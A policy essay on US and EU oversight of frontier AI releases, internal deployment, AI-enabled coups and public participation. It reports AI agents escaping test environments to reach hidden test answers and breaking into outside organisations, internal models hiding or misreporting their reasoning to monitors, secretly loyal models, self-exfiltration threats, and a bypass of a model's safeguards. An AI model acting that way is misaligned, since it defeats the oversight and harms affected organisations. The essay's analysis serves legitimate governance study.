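But an official who does not know whether a product is dangerous may still recognise that the company has not shown it to be safe. Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month when the thalidomide application arrived, and she had no evidence that the drug caused birth defects. She could block it because the company had to supply adequate evidence of safety. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October bill, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, so its officials would need to know much more about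 AI than Kelsey knew about thalidomide.

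## Limits on the government's own power over releases

Congress had passed none of these bills when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026. Officials relied on an export law, gave the company no specific reasons and lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. They may have been right about the danger, but officials can misjudge a danger or misuse this power, so somebody needs to be able to check them too.

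### From the executive order to the secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

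Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners may have a model to themselves. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

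Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. The public could use Fable, while Mythos went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

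On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the behaviour that worried officials. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

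OpenAI had a milder experience with GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

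Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The White House called participation voluntary.

Officials finished the review framework by 1 August but would not publish it. They showed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, and Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

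On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of them. One is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government's only record on its legal authority is a draft of the executive order from nine days before Trump signed it. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege.

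### Whether this is a licensing system

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model without official permission. Lutnick's letter plainly fits this definition because it explicitly required a licence. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the controls on Anthropic became an implicit threat behind every later request. The 28 withheld messages support part of this argument, because they show that officials were approving individual partners from 25 June.

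Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose developers keep their code private. If the framework is a form of licensing, it covers the wrong releases, because it apparently leaves out open-weight models, the only kind that nobody can recall after release.

The administration's defenders also have a serious case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, on the June dispute. By his account, a partner that both sides trusted had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they used export controls as a last resort. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and so had little reason to invent a problem.

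The risk was also plausible. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards keep Fable's users from accessing the same abilities. A new regulation can take months, while a letter like Lutnick's takes effect at once. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials use such blunt tools because the United States has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies.

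Some secrecy is also reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* sees the test as a sound basis for compulsory review later. These points support having an emergency power, but they don't explain why the government should withhold its reasons from the company it is ordering to act.

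### What would show whether the withdrawal was justified

The most useful evidence would be a test of whether Amazon's method let people do anything with Fable that they couldn't do with other models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one. Weaker models, including one whose weights anyone can download, found the same flaws in the software. In one case, Amazon's researchers got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic names could do that too.

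If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable kept almost nothing from attackers. The company stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report, including the government, could repeat the test. Lutnick's letter included no such comparison.

The dates of the government's earlier requests and Anthropic's replies would show whether the company refused to fix the problem. Anthropic's records might show whether anyone had used the method to attack a real system. Officials should also explain why they restricted Mythos. Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards, but Mythos had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to chosen partners.

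The dispute ended ambiguously. The government got a real change, since Anthropic's new filter blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. But Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The researchers' written assessment, with its date, would be better evidence than either side's press statements.

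An official who has just heard about a bypass has little of this evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is serious. A shutdown is then worth it if a serious bypass would do more than ten times as much harm per day as the shutdown. If tests over the weekend reduce the chance to 1%, a serious bypass would have to do more than a hundred times as much harm as the shutdown. A shutdown that was worth ordering before the tests may therefore not be worth continuing after them. On the public evidence, a short pause in June may have been reasonable, but 18 days without either model is hard to justify.

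### How officials could abuse the power

The government could also use this power for purposes unrelated to safety. The table separates what officials have done from what critics fear they might do. Most of the hypothetical cases come from the Center for American Progress.

| Abuse | What has happened | What is hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one company | Officials restricted Anthropic's models by order, and reportedly had no plans to do the same to comparable ones | A president blocks one developer and clears a rival in which his family has invested |
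| Punishing a critic | The defense secretary celebrated the order against a company that his department was already fighting in court | Officials exaggerate a danger to hurt a company |
| Changing what models say | A 2025 executive order told federal agencies not to buy "woke" AI | Officials secretly demand different political answers in return for approving a release |
| Giving allies early access | Officials clear partners for early access and keep the list secret | One party's national committee gets a new model before an election and the other does not |

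None of the facts in the middle column proves an abuse. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, didn't sign the order, and his pleasure at it doesn't show why Lutnick acted. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its model two weeks later, which suggests that officials worried about hacking in general and not only about Anthropic. But the public record doesn't explain why OpenAI got a request before its launch while Anthropic got a legal order three days after its own.

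Conservatives have worried about this kind of power too. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. The power may influence companies even if officials never use it. A chief executive who needs approval for the next model has a reason not to criticise the officials who grant it, and that influence leaves no documents for a court or a journalist to find.

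### Seven safeguards

If the government published its criteria, developers would know in advance which abilities or failures can lead to a restriction. It can publish the standard and keep the test questions secret. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could discover it. Those are sensible questions, but someone other than a developer should decide which scores justify a shutdown.

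Written reasons should state the danger, the evidence, the legal basis, what the company must do to have the order lifted, and why a narrower one would not work. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for much of this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions included whether other models had the same ability and who would decide when to restore access. Officials could put secret evidence in a sealed annex for a judge and a few company staff with security clearances.

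Equal treatment requires officials who restrict one model to test comparable ones, and then restrict those too or explain why not. This makes it harder to single out an enemy, but it could also spread a mistaken restriction to every developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that the standard applied to Fable would halt essentially all new releases if the government applied it to everyone. Officials should therefore test the other models before restricting any of them, unless waiting would be dangerous.

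An expiry date makes officials justify a restriction again once they know more. Lutnick's letter had no expiry date, so Anthropic had to persuade the government to end the order. An emergency order could lapse after seven days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Officials might renew it out of habit, so a second renewal should need a judge's approval.

Court review matters most when officials stretch a law, as they may have done in June. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives its weights or code. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government had a plausible legal framework, partly because a model's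 answers could count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

No judge settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling, but a plaintiff has to keep the case going. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which judges review federal agencies. A new law should remove that exemption for AI models and give the developer a hearing within days.

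A compulsory report to Congress would reach people who can hold hearings and cut budgets. It should go to both parties' senior members on the relevant committees, in secret if necessary, and list the partners who have received early access. Committee members could then question the government if the list included only organisations tied to one party.

A legislative override would be hard to use against a president who wanted to keep a restriction. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the emergency continued. It would be better for any restriction to end after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless Congress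 passes a law to extend it. That would give a president's opponents in Congress some power to end a restriction by doing nothing, which would be dangerous if the threat were real and Congress were deadlocked.

### Prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may require some of these safeguards. It forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the government went to court to stop newspapers from publishing the leaked Pentagon Papers, and the Supreme Court ruled against it 15 days later.

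The US Supreme Court allowed some prior restraint in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. But the censor had to prove that a film was unlawful, could hold it only briefly before going to court, and had to allow for a prompt ruling. If releasing a model counts as speech, an open-ended order blocking a release without giving reasons would probably fail that test.

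Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech, and the answer may depend on whether the government restricts source code, weights or output. Several courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights are harder to defend on that ground, since nobody can read billions of numbers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

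Speech gets less protection when the government objects to what it does rather than to its message. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The same reasoning would probably help the government defend an order about a model's ability to break into computers, but probably not a demand that a model give kinder answers about the president.

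Lawsuits keep ending before courts settle whether the government can constitutionally restrict the release of technical information. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case after others published similar information. In 1999 an appeals panel held that licences for exporting encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2020), the judges avoided a constitutional challenge to arms-export rules by finding that the rules did not apply to the speech in question. Legion's suit ended in much the same way. When the government backs down before a final ruling, it can use the same legally doubtful power again.

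### The June withdrawal with safeguards in place

The government could still have issued its order on the evening of 12 June if the seven safeguards had been law. They would have limited emergency orders to seven days and required a court hearing within four days and a report to Congress within two.

| Safeguard | When it would have operated | Would it have delayed the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Before the launch on 9 June | No |
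| Written reasons | With the letter on 12 June | By an hour or two, unless the reasons could follow the next day |
| Report to Congress | By 14 June | No |
| Equal treatment | Over the first few days, as officials tested other models | No, if an emergency order could come before the tests |
| Court review | By 16 June | No, if the order took effect before the hearing |
| Expiry | 19 June | No |
| Legislative override | Too late to matter | No |

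Only a compulsory hearing before the order would have caused a serious delay, and none of the seven safeguards requires one. Officials also had some time to prepare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The officials who made that request presumably had reasons they could have written down.

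The criteria might have prevented the dispute, since Anthropic could have checked Amazon's method against them before officials used export law. Otherwise, the comparison with other models would probably have mattered most. If officials had found that rival models could do the same things, they would have struggled to defend the order before a judge on 16 June or to renew it on 19 June. Fable and Mythos could then have returned at least 11 days earlier. If officials had found a serious danger, they could have kept the restriction under the same steps and would have had evidence to show Congress.

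Giving written reasons might also have led the government to issue a narrower order. Anthropic's new filter sends blocked requests to an older model, so the government could have told the company to send every request about computer security to that model for a week. People could then have kept using Fable to write essays or analyse data. The actual order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees may have been among the people best able to fix the problem.

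None of these safeguards would have helped with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI received a request, not an order. If officials had to give reasons for every order, they might make more requests instead. The Supreme Court treated a similar tactic as censorship in 1963, when a Rhode Island commission was sending booksellers polite notices about objectionable books, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecution. OpenAI could make the same argument, but a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model is unlikely to sue over a 12-day delay.

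Congress could close this gap by requiring officials to record any request to delay or restrict a release, along with the reason, and send the record to the relevant committees within two days. The request would lapse after a fixed period, as an order would. Officials could still phone a company to ask for more time, but they would have to report the request to Congress.

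## Decisions made before or without a public release

Most of the legal powers described so far apply when a company releases a model or is about to. Senator Warner's July bill sets a deadline 21 days before release, and OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to wait for an assessment before releasing a model to the public. Neither requirement would apply if a developer kept its best model for itself.

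Companies already use models for months before anyone outside can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. It also cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A check on releases does not affect what a company does with a model during that time.

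### Harm during training and testing

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, so holding back a release would not have prevented the break-ins. An OpenAI agent running on two of the company's models left its test environment to find the hidden answers to its test and broke into Hugging Face, The Next Web reported. OpenAI called the break-in an unprecedented security incident, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

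*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists worse things that could happen before a release. Thieves could steal the weights of an internal model, the developer's own staff could misuse it, or a sufficiently capable model could copy itself to outside computers before its training ended. Such a model might also speed up research until people could no longer follow what it was doing. The last two risks are more speculative, but the 2026 incidents show that a test environment can fail.

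A check on training has to work quickly, and the people who notice a problem first are usually junior. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Even if staff stopped a run once a week for no good reason, and each stop wasted an hour plus three more for restarting, the company would lose only 2.4% of its computing time. A saboteur could waste more, but only by persuading senior staff to extend the pauses.

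Slower decisions can have fixed checkpoints. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring approval before training starts, after its first main phase, before internal use, and whenever the company wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. The last checkpoint is easy to overlook because a company can expand a model's access in an afternoon without training or releasing anything. Yet a model with permission to change the company's security software is much more dangerous than the same model when staff can only consult it about code.

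### The models that staff are afraid to release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

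Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company contradicted them in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. That delay is a rare example of a company being cautious before a model exists, although Anthropic chose it voluntarily and outsiders learned of it only afterwards.

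Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The companies could then sell what the models produce, such as scientific results, without giving customers direct access. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it would not prevent another break-in during a test. It would also leave the most capable systems with a few thousand employees, or with the few executives who decide which employees may use them.

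A strict check on releases can have the same effect. If internal models are two months ahead of public ones and a reviewer delays the next release by six more months, the lead grows to eight months. If research also runs at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the company makes as much progress in those eight months as it previously would have in sixteen. The reviewer may still be right to refuse, but whoever can refuse a release should also have some say over what the company does with the model in the meantime.

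### The planned European investigations

The European Commission may be the first authority to test whether its powers apply to what happens inside a company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into the break-ins at both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the AI Office asked about outside evaluation and monitoring, and about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

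*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that it covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports that view, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use.

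One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe at the time, the exemption would be hard to apply to it, though it might still cover the other model. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI's agent ended up in the real world by accident, which is probably not what the drafters meant by that phrase.

Pistillo finds arguments both for and against the Act covering ordinary internal use. An explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which seems to include an internal coding agent. The same passage exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for an agent that sorts its invoices, but hardly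 for one that helps build the next model it will sell.

Another exemption covers models developed solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it by analogy with European chemicals law, which treats work on less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions as scientific research, and trials in a pilot plant as product development. On this reading, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a frontier model that speeds up its developer's next training run would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect, since pure science can also be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider.

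California's SB 53 is clearer. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and to send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. But it gives no official the power to stop that use. A better European rule would apply to any model above the AI Act's computing threshold from the day its developer lets it act on live networks or gives it to staff for their work, even if the developer never releases it. Small research models would remain exempt.

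### How a few people could use AI to seize power

An internal model that does exactly what its owners want could also be dangerous if they misuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, which was far beyond what AI could do at the time. It rests on three premises, any one of which would make a coup easier.

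One premise is that AI will replace people who can refuse orders. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and a coup fails if enough of them stay at home. A leader whose soldiers and officials were obedient machines would not have this problem. The leader would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

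Developers can train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts do, but this is a good safeguard only if someone other than the leader decides what the systems will refuse. Davidson and colleagues agree that such systems will not be slavishly loyal to a leader by default. But in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law is, and a head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army. A country that fears war may also put robots into service before anyone has settled whom they should obey.

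The next premise is that an AI system may be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but the models' deceptions were basic and easy to discover. In 2025, planting a secret loyalty in a major model would have taken extensive technical work, and any of the engineers involved could have reported it. Davidson and colleagues expect this protection to disappear once AI systems do most of the development. A chief executive could then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until the models were running military equipment.

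This is the most speculative part of the argument. A plotter would have to make a loyalty survive several rounds of training and unforeseen situations, and developers currently struggle to make models do what they want even in tests. Forethought replies that a failed attempt could still be dangerous, because a system that only pretended to be loyal might help with the coup and then take power itself. Methods of detection may also improve, though a lot depends on whether auditors will have tools as good as the builders' and can examine the training data and code as well as the finished model.

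The last premise is that someone could gain exclusive access to advanced AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, a government could merge them into one project, and a company whose AI improves itself could get far ahead of its rivals. Inside a company, the chief executive could demand a version of the AI without safeguards or monitoring while restricting everyone else's access.

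The main objection is that if several companies have similar models, each can help defend against the others. Forethought noted that three companies had led a difficult science test by April 2025. A two-month lead seems too short to overthrow a government at the current pace of research, but it would be far more worrying if research ran ten times as fast, because two months would then contain twenty months of progress. The sources in Mills' report describe a wide gap between internal and public models, but outsiders cannot measure it, especially if a company is hiding it.

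| Danger | Checks that Forethought proposes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI replaces staff | Train AI to follow the law; divide command of military AI so that nobody controls enough for a coup | The law may be unclear when it matters most |
| Systems are secretly loyal | Audit models, training data and code; guard them even against senior executives; buy military AI from several developers | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit |
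| A few people have exclusive access | Share abilities with more staff, auditors, and both the executive and the legislature; log internal use and review the logs | More people could leak or misuse a dangerous model |

A leader bent on taking power would try to remove these checks, but Davidson and colleagues argue that they would still help. Removing some of them would require another party's consent, and many plotters are opportunists who would never start unless they already had the means. That seems right, and it is a reason to adopt the checks early, before the people who would have to accept them know who would gain from their absence.

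A company can share access to a dangerous model without releasing it to the public. A few hundred auditors, legislative staff and outside researchers could use the model on the company's servers, under the same monitoring as employees. They would know roughly what it could do, so an executive could not easily hide a large lead in capabilities, and it would be no easier for criminals to obtain the model.

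### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A developer can also restrict what a customer does with a model. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over two such restrictions on Claude, which Anthropic supplied under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

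Each side was claiming the right to settle cases that the law leaves open. The department said it did not intend to do either thing, but that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Anthropic argued that its models were not yet reliable enough to fire weapons on their own, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On surveillance, Amodei later explained in his June essay that the government can buy data Americans have shared with private companies, and that AI could use it to infer intimate details of everyone's life. He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but wants courts and lawmakers to oversee them and wants their domestic use banned.

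Anthropic refused to give way by the department's deadline of 27 February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

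Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently on whether to protect it while the cases continued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked Trump's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and noted that the department could simply stop buying Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The judges thought Anthropic's losses would be mainly financial, and they were reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during a war. Neither ruling decided whether a supplier should be able to limit how the armed forces use its model.

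The dispute casts doubt on Forethought's hope that contract terms would be hard to remove because a government cannot rewrite them alone. The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could turn to a competitor and try to ruin Anthropic's business with other customers. The restriction might have held better if every major developer had insisted on it.

The department also had a reasonable point, because a company that can forbid a particular use gives its unelected chief executive a kind of veto over military policy, which could obstruct a justified operation. It would be better for Congress to write both limits into law, binding every supplier and every later defense secretary, and to let inspectors with security clearances check the logs. Until then, a contract may be the only restriction on some secret uses of AI, which is a reason to keep it even if a company is not the ideal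 body to hold that power.

### A safety board for a government project

A contract would not help if the government built the most capable models itself. Hastings-Woodhouse considers what should happen if the United States put all work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every mental task) into one government project, but takes no position on whether this would be a good idea. Forethought would avoid such a project unless it were necessary to reduce other dangers, because it would give its leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

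The project would have a civilian board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress. The board would have to approve each training run at a new scale and each main research use of an internal model, and could halt either. Its decisions would be binding, unlike the advice of the existing safety board for nuclear weapons facilities, which the Energy Department may decline. Important or irreversible steps would need more than a simple majority. The project could not take a step until its technical teams had shown that it was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to cause delays, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's.

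The board would not decide what to do with the technology. Elected leaders and their advisers would handle negotiations with a rival country after a pause, for example. This limit is meant to keep a handful of experts from running the country's strategy, but Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no clear line between safety and strategy.

A crisis would make that line very hard to keep. Suppose the board will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe from a training run, and the project's risk team estimates a 3% chance for the next one. Intelligence officials then report that a rival country is two months from building a similar system, and the president thinks there is a 10% chance that this would end in catastrophe. If the board considers only technical safety, it must refuse the run, which largely determines whether the country stays in the race. If it also considers the rival, it is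 openly making strategy.

The president may not be right to go ahead either. If the run would completely remove the danger from the rival, it is the safer choice whenever that danger exceeds 3%, but if it would only halve the danger, the danger has to exceed 6%. The 10% figure could also easily be wrong. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, later concluded that mistaken reports of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the officials who track rivals separate from the teams building the AI, because those teams might exaggerate a threat to justify going faster.

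Halting a model during a crisis could also be dangerous in itself. If an internal model were defending military networks during an attack, switching it off would be a military decision, whatever the board's reasons. The proposal lets the board approve some uses and not others, so the board could instead forbid the model to work on its successor but let it keep defending the networks.

It would be easier to separate estimating a risk from accepting it. The risk team would estimate the danger, and the board would halt anything above the agreed limit. The president could override a halt only with the agreement of senior members of Congress from both parties. The override would be a signed document that covered only one training run and stated the estimate and the reason for accepting the risk. Nobody could change the estimate. This would give elected leaders the final decision, which the proposal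 tried to avoid for questions of safety, but it would stop them from pretending that the experts agreed.

The board's override would have little effect if the president could replace its members. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them much like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors. President Trump dismissed one of those commissioners in June 2025 without giving a reason, and the Supreme Court that year let him remove members of several other independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. Legal protection from dismissal might therefore not last through a crisis, but a technical safeguard could at least gain some time. If a large training run needed two digital keys to start and the board held one, a president who wanted to go ahead would have to get the board's key or have engineers rebuild the system without it. More people would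 then learn of the dispute before the run began.

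## What part the public can have in these decisions

A safety board of that kind would consist of experts, and only the president and senior members of Congress could overrule it. The public would influence it through elections, which happen every few years and depend on dozens of other issues. Many people want more caution than they are getting. In polls that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development.

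Polls are a poor guide to decisions about any particular release, because someone who tells a pollster that slower development is fine hasn't had to say how much slower, or what they would give up for it.

### Three reasons to involve the public

People want the public to take part in these decisions for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different design. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) finds three in democratic theory: democracy shares power among moral equals, brings more knowledge to a decision, and makes the use of power legitimate.

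The first argument for involving the public is about rights. If a criminal uses a new model to steal a hospital's records, the patients suffer from a risk that a company chose to take for them. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to the public is strongest when it greatly harms or benefits outsiders, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Releasing a dangerous model meets those conditions. If people have a right to a say, letting them advise the company isn't enough, because a company that can ignore their advice hasn't given them any power. Everyone affected should also have an equal vote, or an equal chance of joining the group that votes, whether or not they have anything new to contribute.

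A company that mainly wants the public's knowledge should look for people with relevant and varied experience, and doesn't need a representative sample. For example, the person who runs the computers at a small rural hospital knows how many weeks it takes to install a security update, which affects how much damage a model capable of hacking could do. Variety matters because a thousand people who have all read the same article add little, as do reviewers who share a briefing. It may be enough for participants to give advice without having a vote, provided that someone at the company reads it.

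Consent requires publicity above all, since people can't accept a process they have never heard of. Ireland has tried to win consent with citizens' assemblies, groups chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. One Project's *How to Make AI* credits them with breaking decades of deadlock over same-sex marriage and abortion. But an assembly of a hundred people can't consent on behalf of the millions who didn't take part. Both questions then went to referendums, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change on abortion. In 2024, however, voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments that had also begun in an assembly, after the government had weakened the assembly's wording on care.

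A process may serve one of these purposes and fail the others. In 2025, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for (Landemore, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, 2026). The company may have learned a lot, but the users gained no power over it, and people who don't use Claude had no part. A referendum on releasing one model would give everybody a vote, but the company would learn almost nothing about whether the model was safe.

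### The Democracy Levels

Companies often describe very different arrangements as democratic. Ovadya and colleagues therefore propose a scale for measuring how much power a company or government has really handed over. It is modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. The examples in the table apply it to an AI release.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | Executives release a model |
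| 1 | The company, after public advice on a question it chose | Executives read a citizens' report, then do as they like |
| 2 | The public process, unless the company amends or vetoes the result under rules fixed beforehand | Citizens write a complete release standard, which applies by default |
| 3 | The public process, with no veto | The company must follow the citizens' standard |
| 4 | As at Level 3, and the process starts automatically | A model reaches a danger threshold, which triggers a binding public decision |
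| 5 | Public bodies, which also decide when and how such processes take place | Citizens can change the threshold and the procedure |

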